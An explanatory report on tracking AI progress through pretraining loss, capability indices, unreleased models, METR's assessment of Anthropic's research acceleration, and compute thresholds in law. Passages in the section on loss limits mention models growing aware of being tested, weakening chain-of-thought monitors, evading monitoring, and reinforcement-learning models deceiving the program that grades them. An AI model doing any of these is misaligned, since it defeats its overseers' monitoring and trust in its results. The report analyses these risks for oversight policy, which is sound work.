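Pretraining loss is the average error of a base model (one that has gone through pretraining but not reinforcement learning) when it predicts text it has never seen, so lower is better. Estimates of lag, and the indices and rankings they draw on, are instead based on finished models attempting tasks. Developers use pretraining loss in their own research but rarely publish it, though OpenAI and Anthropic both did so in late 2026.

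### From probabilities to perplexity

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the whole text. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) explains this with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The probabilities below are invented.

| Next token | Probability the model gave it | Loss |
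|---|---|---|
| really | 10% | 2.30 |
| like | 50% | 0.69 |
| chocolate | 5% | 3.00 |
| Average | | 2.00 |

The average is the model's loss on this text, also called its log-perplexity. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, here about 7.4. This means the model's uncertainty was, on average, equivalent to a choice among 7.4 equally likely tokens. A token's loss is 0 if the model gave it a 100% chance and 4.6 if the model gave it a 1% chance.

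### Why prediction might track ability

Pachocki describes pretraining as training a compressor on a very large dataset. Prediction and compression are equivalent because a program can store a text by using short codes for tokens a model rates as likely and long codes for unlikely ones. If two models split a text into the same tokens, the program could store it in about 16% less space using a model with a loss of 0.76 than using one with a loss of 0.91.

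To compress a text well, a model has to capture whatever produced it. In a computer program, simple syntax rules are enough to predict a closing bracket, but predicting a function's return value may require working out what the function does. Once a model has learned the easy patterns, it can lower its loss further only by getting more of the hard tokens right. In *GPT 4.5*, a page of annotated quotations, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 team associated lower loss with greater intelligence in "intangible" ways.

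The connection between loss and capability is loose because loss gives every token the same weight, and most tokens are easy. Suppose that one token in 200 requires real reasoning, and that a new model raises the probability of the right answer on those tokens from 1% to 90%. Its loss falls by 0.0225. Another model could achieve about the same fall by improving slightly everywhere, for example by raising the probability of each right token from 40% to 41%. The first model can do something new and the second probably can't, even though their losses are about the same. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

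Loss avoids several problems of benchmarks. Nobody has to write questions or mark answers, and the result doesn't depend on a scaffold or a reasoning setting. Loss also has no equivalent of a perfect score that the best models have nearly reached. It must have a floor, because some tokens are unpredictable even in principle, but nobody knows where the floor is. If the floor is 0.60 for a given text, a fall in loss from 0.91 to 0.76 removes almost half of the avoidable error. If the floor is 0.30, the same fall removes only about a quarter. Equal falls in loss are therefore not necessarily equal gains in capability, and the same is true of equal rises in the ECI.

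### OpenAI's curve

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki published a chart of the log-perplexity of 13 models that OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5, measured on the same sample of the company's own code. The chart ends with GPT-6.2 Astra and an unreleased model. The GPT-4.5 team considered this private code its best test text because they knew it was not publicly available. A model is therefore unlikely to have memorised it, but outsiders can't repeat the measurement.

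The first two columns below give the main levels listed in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column gives the probability the model would have to assign to every correct token to produce the same loss.

| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
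| Model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.70 to 0.68 | 2.01 to 1.97 | 50% to 51% |

Most of the fall in loss since GPT-4 came in 2026. thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite coming out almost three years apart, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress between them came from later stages of training and from reasoning. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model from early 2025, which had a loss of about 0.876, compared with about 0.904 for GPT-4o, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the exchange between the two companies. OpenAI's next models had higher losses, and GPT-5.5, more than a year later, had about the same loss as GPT-4.5. A frontier series based on OpenAI's lowest loss would therefore have been flat for roughly a year while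 the best ECI score kept rising.

### The break in February 2026

METR fitted two joined lines to these figures, leaving out the unreleased model. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the earlier pace and less than five months at the later one.

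The ratio of seven is uncertain, and METR gives a range of roughly four to ten depending on how it fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The earlier line also averages two different periods. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which came out at most 15 months apart. At 0.022 a year, that drop would have taken more than three and a half years. The curve was then almost flat until the end of 2025. Without GPT-3.5, the earlier line would probably be flatter and the ratio larger. But the pace in 2026 would look less exceptional if it were compared with only the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

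Steady growth in computing power alone would not normally accelerate progress. In the usual scaling laws, the part of the loss above the floor shrinks by a fixed fraction each time compute is multiplied by a given factor. Suppose this part starts at 0.40 and falls by a fifth with every tenfold increase in compute. The first increase lowers the loss by 0.080, the second by 0.064 and the third by 0.051. If compute grows tenfold at regular intervals, the loss therefore falls more slowly over time. A speed-up requires faster growth in compute, better training methods or data, or a change in what the test measures.

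gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a more ordinary explanation and criticises METR for leaving it out. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Around March 2026 it finished a model with the code name Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then train larger models in quick succession with computing power that it had not been able to use well before. On this account, the steep line shows one company catching up, and the fall should slow once the backlog is used up.

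If this is right, an average over the whole period describes OpenAI's pace better than either line. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to the 2026 model with a loss of 0.76, the loss fell by a little over 0.04 a year, about twice METR's earlier rate and just over a quarter of the later one.

Anthropic's figures, published in December, are a partial check because Anthropic did not have the same stall. Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly, and that part of the difference may be because OpenAI's curve had been so flat. This suggests that the catch-up explains some of OpenAI's acceleration and that something else also sped up pretraining, but data from one more company is weak evidence for the second claim.

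More data would help separate the explanations. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. If the 2026 models lie on the line set by the earlier ones, the improvement came mostly from more compute, and if they lie below it, OpenAI's methods or data improved. It would also help to know when each model finished pretraining, because the chart uses release or evaluation dates, and holding a base model back for several months makes progress look later than it was. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss to three decimal places, so they probably share a base model and are not independent results.

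The test text may distort the curve. thezvi reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects its shape is a measurement artefact. thezvi doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits the sample is small. Random error is unlikely to explain the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 in 2026. If the sample had 100,000 independent tokens and the losses on single tokens had a standard deviation of 2, the average would have a standard error of about 0.006, and the fall would be more than 20 times as large. Chance would be a serious possibility only if the sample had just a few thousand tokens. Small differences, such as 0.904 for GPT-4o against 0.902 for o3, could easily be noise.

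The sample's narrowness is a bigger problem than its small size. All the text is code from one company, so a developer that puts more code into its training data will lower this loss even if the model gets no better at anything else. Raschka mentions the share of code in the training mix among the unglamorous details that laboratories work on. Repeating the measurement on prose, mathematics and other companies' code would show how much of the fall in loss is specific to programming.

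OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi says the chart may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer split the same code into 5% fewer tokens, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would be equivalent to 0.859 per old token, and its improvement over GPT-4 would be 0.051 instead of 0.006. The curve before 2026 would then be steeper than it looks, and the acceleration would be smaller.

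### What reinforcement learning adds

Kaplan replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss curve. It runs from Claude 1 in 2023 to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, as 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He objects to using it alone mainly because it misses reinforcement learning. He supports this with scores on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, and oaoage lists these scores alongside the losses.

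| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The three Claude models have nearly the same loss, but their ECI scores differ by up to 10 points, or more than eight months of progress at the index's recent pace. Loss also puts two of the OpenAI models in the wrong order, since GPT-4.5 predicts text clearly better than o3 but scores 12 points lower on the ECI.

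Loss tracks the index better among models without large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. GPT-4.5's loss is 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and its index is 10 points higher. This is only one pair, but it fits the view that loss measures the pretrained model well and leaves out what developers add afterward. Loss also leaves out the effect of reasoning at answer time. Pachocki acknowledges that a written chain of thought does not reduce a model's perplexity, even though it greatly improves performance on hard problems.

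The relationship between loss and capability is not fixed, however. If every 0.028 fall in loss added 10 points to the ECI, the 2026 pace of 0.156 a year would have raised the index by 56 points a year. It has been rising by about 14 points a year, and METR finds no break in the ECI, or in METR's own capability index, that matches the break in OpenAI's loss.

METR researchers proposed an explanation for this mismatch in a note on 5 December, which Techkoll describes as less thoroughly reviewed than METR's usual reports. Models differ in how well they predict text and in how effectively they use a large number of output tokens. Benchmarks such as those in the ECI generally allow long answers, so progress in either ability raises the score. OpenAI may have improved mostly the use of output tokens in 2024 and 2025 and mostly prediction in 2026. For example, if better use of output tokens added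 12 points one year and 4 the next, while better prediction added 2 and then 10, the index would rise by 14 points both years, but the loss would fall much faster in the second.

Testers could check this by running the same models on benchmarks with an output budget too small for long reasoning. If the hypothesis is right, these scores should start rising faster in early 2026, roughly when the loss starts falling faster. If these scores show no break either, the fall in loss has probably not brought a matching gain in ability on those benchmarks, though it could still have improved abilities that current benchmarks don't cover.

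### Comparing one developer with another

A loss figure is an average per token, and each company splits text into tokens in its own way. Suppose two companies' models predict the same 100 bytes of text (roughly 100 characters) equally well.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the text | 25 | 32 |
| Loss per token | 0.80 | 0.625 |
| Total loss | 20 | 20 |
| Loss per byte | 0.20 | 0.20 |

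Company B seems far ahead because it spreads the same total loss over more tokens. Under a limit of 0.70 per token, it would already have passed the limit, while Company A could go on training better models. Anthropic would be in Company B's position, according to *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). Its tokenizer produces many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so its models would reach a naive limit sooner. Several OpenAI staff quickly replied that the company had not made a specific proposal and that an adjustment would be easy.

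The adjustment is to divide the total loss by the number of bytes:

loss per byte = loss per token × (tokens ÷ bytes).

This removes the effect of the tokenizer, but the two companies' published curves would still not be comparable, because each company measured its loss on its own code. One codebase may contain more repetitive set-up files, which any model predicts easily, while the other may contain more unusual research code.

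According to oaoage, Kaplan holds that only the slopes of the two curves can be compared. Even slopes can mislead when the tokenizers differ. In the table, a fall of 0.10 per token lowers total loss by 2.5 units for Company A and 3.2 for Company B, so equal slopes would hide faster progress at Company B. Comparing percentage falls would remove the effect of the different tokenizers, as long as neither company changed its own, but not the effect of the different texts.

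Scoring every model on the same text, per byte, would solve both problems and show whose model predicts it better, and by how much. The text would have to remain secret, because a company could otherwise train on it by accident or on purpose, and it would need to cover much more than code. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a reasonable third party could put together such a text fairly easily. The testers would also have to agree on details such as how much preceding text a model may see, since more context usually makes the next token easier to predict.

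### Loss as the basis for a limit

Pachocki wants developers to adopt "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of misbehaviour in a model's written reasoning. Pachocki expects that as loss falls, these monitors and other current auditing methods will become less effective, and models will become more aware that they are being tested. He does not know which abilities will emerge between 0.70 and 0.68, and thinks that today's tests may not cover them.

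That uncertainty is a good argument for including loss. A benchmark can only detect abilities that somebody thought to test, while a fall in loss can show that a model has changed before anyone knows how. Developers can also predict loss from smaller training runs, so they could tell in advance whether a planned model would probably cross the limit on loss. Unlike a limit on computing power, a limit on loss accounts for better algorithms, a point thezvi quotes from a METR employee speaking personally.

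A limit would also give companies a reason to make their loss look worse. Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describe the extreme case of a model that never writes the letter Z. It would assign zero probability to any token containing that letter, so its perplexity would be infinite, but it could still be extremely capable.

In a subtler version, a company trains its model to put 5% of its probability on a meaningless token at every step, and filters that token out when the model is in use. The probability of each correct token falls by 5%, so the loss rises by 0.051. At the 2026 pace, this gives the company four months of extra room under the limit and barely reduces the model's ability.

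Auditors could look for such tricks by reading the training code and data, or briefly retraining the model to bring out abilities the company has hidden. Larsen and colleagues expect auditors to notice blatant cases, but are less sure about changes with a legitimate purpose, such as training a model to predict several tokens at once, using an unusual tokenizer, or adding data that happens to worsen the score. Davidmanheim thinks the loss of a base model is still harder to game than most other plausible measures. Both views can be right if the limit includes auditors who can inspect the training, but Pachocki's post does not say who would decide whether a company had complied.

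Companies that honestly complied with a pause could still discover better training methods without using them in a large model. If these discoveries kept lowering the achievable loss by 0.156 a year, the next model after a one-year freeze at 0.76 could reach about 0.60, crossing the range that worries Pachocki in one step. The unused methods could also leak to a developer that had not agreed to the limit.

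Larsen and colleagues accept this objection but point out that nearly every way of slowing AI lets some kind of progress build up. In their view, the delay is harmful overall only if the faster progress afterwards does more harm than the extra time did good. Lifting the limit gradually would reduce the jump, and the accumulated methods would do no harm if the limit stayed in place. They would prefer to restrict research into pretraining algorithms as well, though compliance would be much harder to verify than the loss of a finished base model.

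Reinforcement learning is the more serious gap. A limit on pretraining loss alone would have allowed the whole advance from GPT-4o to o3. Larsen and colleagues think today's base models may already be good enough to become superhuman AI researchers through further training alone. Such systems could then help build even more capable ones despite the limit. They conclude that the proposal is incomplete but better than nothing, because a first standard could be extended later.

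Kaplan also objects that a limit on pretraining could push companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which may be the riskier of the two. Lorica notes that reinforcement learning has its own alignment problems. For example, a model can earn its reward by deceiving the program that grades it. If a limit moved enough work into reinforcement learning, it could increase the overall risk even if pretraining loss did not change. Larsen and colleagues' reply does not fully answer this objection, because it mainly treats advances outside pretraining as something the limit fails to cover. The size of this shift is unknown, because companies already have strong commercial reasons to do as much reinforcement learning as they can.

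Kaplan would track general capability together with the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. He also offers to share data with OpenAI and others. The two companies' positions are closer than the argument over loss suggests, since Pachocki's proposal already includes "other measurements". If developers had agreed in 2024 to stop at either a loss of 0.89 or an AECI of 140, GPT-4.5 would have crossed only the loss threshold and o3 only the AECI threshold.

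## Models that have not been released

The loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic published both end with models that nobody outside the companies could use. Such models count towards the internal frontier but not the public one, and most indices, rankings and estimates of lag leave them out.

OpenAI's work in mathematics in autumn 2026 is the clearest public sign that the difference between released and unreleased models can be large. On 6 October, the company posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional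 Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that in December an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology.

These results show some of what the best unreleased models could do, but not how far ahead of the best released models they were. Measuring that would require testing the released models on the same 4,000 problems with the same computing budget. Some of the apparent gap might be due to a difference in budget.

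### The delay before release

If a company's models improve by *r* points a year and it releases each one *d* years after finishing it, its internal frontier is about *r* × *d* points ahead of its best released model. At 14 points a year, a two-month delay produces a gap of 2.3 points. At 29 points a year, roughly Anthropic's recent pace on its own index, the gap is 4.8 points.

A change in the delay also distorts the pace that outsiders see. Suppose a company's internal frontier rises steadily by 14 points in a year, while the delay grows from one month to four. The public frontier then shows only nine months of progress that year, or 10.5 points. Progress appears to have slowed by a quarter, although the company's internal pace has not changed.

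Scores for Anthropic's unreleased models give a rare measure of the gap between released and unreleased models. 新智元's *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026) lists four unreleased models that METR described after visiting the company. One dates from 2022, and Anthropic finished the other three between July and October 2026. The newest, "Model 4", scored 178.6 on the AECI, Anthropic's in-house version of the ECI, compared with 174.5 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 172.5 for Claude Mythos 5.1, both of which have been released.

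Model 4's lead of 4.1 points over Opus 5.5 equals a little under two months of progress at Anthropic's recent pace, or three and a half months at 14 points a year. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and if that model was developed from Model 4, the gap lasted only weeks. Fable 5.2's public record of 174 on Epoch's index is not comparable with Model 4's 178.6 on Anthropic's, because the two indices use different tests. The highest score on Epoch's index before Fable 5.2 was 169, so if Epoch has rated Opus 5.5, its score there must be at least five points lower than on Anthropic's index.

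### Claude Mythos Preview on Anthropic's index

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 without releasing it to the general public. The company had fitted a trend line to the AECI scores of eight of its leading models up to Claude Opus 4.6, and that line rises by 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above the line, according to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7 (a technical report that accompanies a new model). Dividing 5.8 by 13.6 gives 0.43 years, so the model came about five months ahead of the company's trend.

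Opus 4.7 followed nine days later and was only 1.0 point above the same line, within the usual scatter. This made Mythos Preview look like an exception. Mythos Preview belonged to a new family of models above Opus in Anthropic's range, and a company that starts building a stronger kind of model can make a one-time gain of several points without improving its methods any faster. But Opus 4.7 is poor evidence on whether Mythos Preview was speeding up Anthropic's research, because it probably came too soon to benefit much from any speedup.

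Anthropic's estimate of its new pace depended heavily on where it placed the bend in the trend line. With a bend at Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic calculated that its pace had risen from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, or 1.9 times. With a bend one model later, at Opus 4.6, the pace rose from 15.7 to 67.4, or 4.3 times. The second estimate relies almost entirely on Mythos Preview and a two-month period. METR's time horizon could not help decide between the estimates, because Mythos Preview had reached the limit of METR's tasks.

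### One company's jump and the field's record

A company's new model raises the field's frontier only by the amount by which its score exceeds the existing record. Suppose a company's best model scores 150 and a rival holds the record at 154. If the company's next model scores 156, its own best score rises by six points, or about five months of progress at 14 points a year, but the field's record rises by only two points, or less than two months of progress.

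The field-wide record did not jump in the first half of 2026 as Anthropic's line did. In early February, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex held the public record with an ECI of 155.9, about one point below Epoch's trend line for reasoning models. In June, Claude Fable 5 reached about 162.5, roughly one point above the trend line. Over those four months, the record therefore rose only about two points more than the trend line did.

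This comparison is indirect. Mythos Preview is missing from the public record, so the true frontier may have been higher in April and May than Epoch's data show. Epoch also fitted its line to data that include Fable 5, which pulls the line slightly towards that model. Still, the public record does not support the idea that the whole field had jumped ahead by five months.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

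As Anthropic points out, public benchmarks can't measure how much AI speeds up AI development, so the evidence has to come from inside the companies. METR gathered such evidence at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

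METR worked from records and conversations, and neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models themselves (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). For each model, METR had the date on which most Anthropic employees could start using it. Using these dates instead of release dates removes the distortion caused by changes in how long models are held before release.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence METR could publish was the AECI, and the estimated speedup depends on how an analyst treats those scores.

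| Estimate | Later pace compared with earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's main AECI analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR, with models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. Brinsa reports that changing that assumption produced the range from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Lewis's objection to the ECI therefore applies to the AECI too. The top of the scale is also becoming less reliable as Anthropic's models saturate the benchmarks.

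The unreleased models helped distinguish a single jump from a lasting change of pace. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the public models alone could fit one jump at Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged pace, but that the internal models rule this out. A rough calculation supports this argument. On Anthropic's chart, Mythos Preview scored about 161 in April. If the company had then returned to 13.6 points a year, its best model would have scored about 168 in early October. Model 4 scored 178.6, almost 11 points higher. That is a large difference even on an uncertain scale, provided that Anthropic did not rescale the index in between.

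AI capability can both jump and start improving faster. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart with a jump at Mythos Preview and found that a slope 1.63 times the earlier one matched the data after the jump quite well. dprkay suspects that the acceleration was nearer 1.5 times for much of 2026 and reached two times only recently. The chart has too few models, and the estimate for each is too uncertain, to decide between a jump with a steeper slope and METR's single bend.

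### Catching up or speeding up

Anthropic's acceleration might also simply be the gain from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, arriving a year later than at OpenAI. nostalgebraist (2024) raises this possibility in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that was still growing in late 2026, after separating the public ECI record by company. OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024, around the time reasoning models arrived, while Anthropic's roughly doubled only in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so the frontier's pace did not double twice.

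METR's lower figure of 1.4 for all developers fits this account, because the earlier period in that comparison already includes most of OpenAI's faster progress. METR offers two other explanations for the gap between 1.4 and 1.9, that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Any of the three explanations would make 1.9 a poor estimate for the field. But 1.4 is still above one, so if it is right, the field sped up again after its acceleration in 2024, though by much less than Anthropic did.

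The causes of the acceleration inside Anthropic are harder to establish. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not produce it. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026, but thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Two of the eleven researchers METR quotes mentioned hiring, and one of them called it the biggest factor. METR's account is therefore compatible with nostalgebraist's explanation of how the acceleration began.

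Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, has estimated how much AI would have to help to double the pace of progress. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), she treats progress as the product of training compute and better methods, so their growth rates add up. If each contributes one unit a year and compute keeps growing at the same rate, methods must contribute three units instead of one to raise the total from two to four. If methods initially contributed two-thirds of progress, they would need to improve 2.5 times as fast.

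Researchers also need compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and this compute matter equally, so multiplying labour by four only doubles the rate of discovery. The required speed-up in methods of two to three times would then take four to nine times as much effective labour. Faster research also uses up the easiest discoveries sooner, so she puts the current requirement at perhaps ten times as much.

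In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure, voting with emoji that the best internal model made them, on average, about 12 times faster at their own work. The agreement is weak evidence because METR treats the polls as very loose and Cotra's result is sensitive to her assumptions. If labour matters somewhat more than compute, so that labour's exponent is 0.6 instead of 0.5, a 2.5-fold speed-up in methods requires only 4.6 times as much labour. If the exponent is 0.4, a threefold speed-up requires almost 16 times as much.

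The assessment's figures also describe only tasks with clear answers, and METR does not know how well they carry over to broader abilities. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, still considers the finding significant, partly because METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't examine METR's conclusion about bottlenecks because Anthropic redacted the details.

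### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The redacted material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could accelerate other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and indicate where they depended on redacted material.

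METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine them. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the speed-up came from AI. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the company's scaling policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to put an exact figure on AI's contribution.

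An earlier disagreement between Anthropic and METR shows why access to the private evidence matters. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's public risk report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. The private version gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher value as plausible, though Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

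METR's independence also had limits. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and partway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

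The result did not simply confirm what METR's staff already believed, which is somewhat reassuring. Mowshowitz notes that the team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, one of its researchers, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

### Access for outside evaluators

An ordinary evaluation before release gives outsiders much less. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) received scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It could also use the model for ten business days with its reasoning visible. METR (2026) also had ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5 and ran five tasks. One of its questions was whether AI had already dramatically accelerated Anthropic's research while the company was developing the model, and a few tests of a finished model can provide little evidence about that.

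More data also lets an evaluator check a company's reasoning. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. But it found the report's evidence inadequate to establish this, and based its conclusion partly on its own tests. It found, for example, that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one.

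In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to closer and longer-lasting arrangements. *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) describes Anthropic's terms, and *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes OpenAI's.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each group |
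| Company's control over publication | Can require narrow redactions, but cannot veto reports | Can redact confidential information and request delays |

Lasting access should help most with establishing when new models appear. Evaluators whose visit ends in October will miss a model that the company finishes in December, while those who stay can record when staff start using each new model. Their reports may still reach the public late, particularly if a company asks for a delay. Other evaluators at Anthropic also have less access than METR.

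### No common figure across developers

Companies now publish more about their internal progress, but in different units. Anthropic has its AECI and the internal measurements it released in September 2026. OpenAI has published its loss on its own code, and both OpenAI and Google have published the task-length estimates that Naam used. Each task-length estimate describes a company's own work, so if one company's engineers tend to give AI tidier tasks, its models will appear to handle longer tasks even if they are no better.

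Embedded evaluators alone are not enough to compare companies' unreleased models. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, but the agreements don't require the two companies to submit their best internal models to the same tests. A comparison would also need a common date, because one company could otherwise submit a model in its first week of internal use and another a model it had used for months.

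The nearest precedent is METR's work in spring 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models and read non-public evidence. According to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company could approve which non-public evidence to make public. The project concerned the risk that AI agents might cause harm inside these companies, so it was not designed to rank their models.

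An evaluator with similar access could run one set of tests on every company's best internal model and publish only the highest score, without naming the company. This would measure the participating companies' internal frontier while revealing little about any one of them. The tests would need to include difficult tasks that none of the companies had seen, and METR ran short of such tasks when it tested Claude Mythos 5 in June.

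## How laws and company policies define the frontier

Regulators often need to know whether a model is at the frontier before anyone can test it. A developer has to protect a model's weights as soon as training produces them, and its staff may use the model for months before outsiders see it. A rule that applied only after a model had a benchmark score would not cover training or early internal use.

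California, New York and the European Union therefore use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. A developer can estimate it when planning the model:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. This figure doesn't depend on prompts or scaffolds, and an auditor can check it against records of chip use. Compute is expensive, so a high compute threshold exempts universities and most small companies. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends compute as a first filter for finding models that deserve closer scrutiny, but recommends that regulators update the thresholds and combine them with other measures.

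### Three legal definitions

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained on broad data with more than 10²⁶ operations. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that the total includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a "frontier developer". According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, those with annual revenues above $500 million are "large frontier developers", the main target of the law.

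New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its original version would have covered a model only if, among other conditions, its compute cost more than $100 million. For models distilled from a frontier model, the threshold was $5 million, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The final version follows California on which models it covers, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that lawmakers also replaced a compute test for large developers with a revenue test.

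The EU AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk", which include any model whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This definition is relative and based on capability, but the Act presumes that a model meets it if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer can try to rebut that presumption.

| | California | New York | EU |
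|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁵ operations |
| Later training counts? | Yes | Yes | Yes, and so does generating synthetic training data |
| Applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025 |
| Can a regulator add a model below the threshold? | No | Not under the definition itself | Yes |

### Frontier models below the threshold

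Many of Anthropic's recent models fall outside the American definitions. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan and his co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most Claude models released that year used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, in many cases far fewer, and that some of these models had advanced the frontier. Kaplan also thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations in a single training run.

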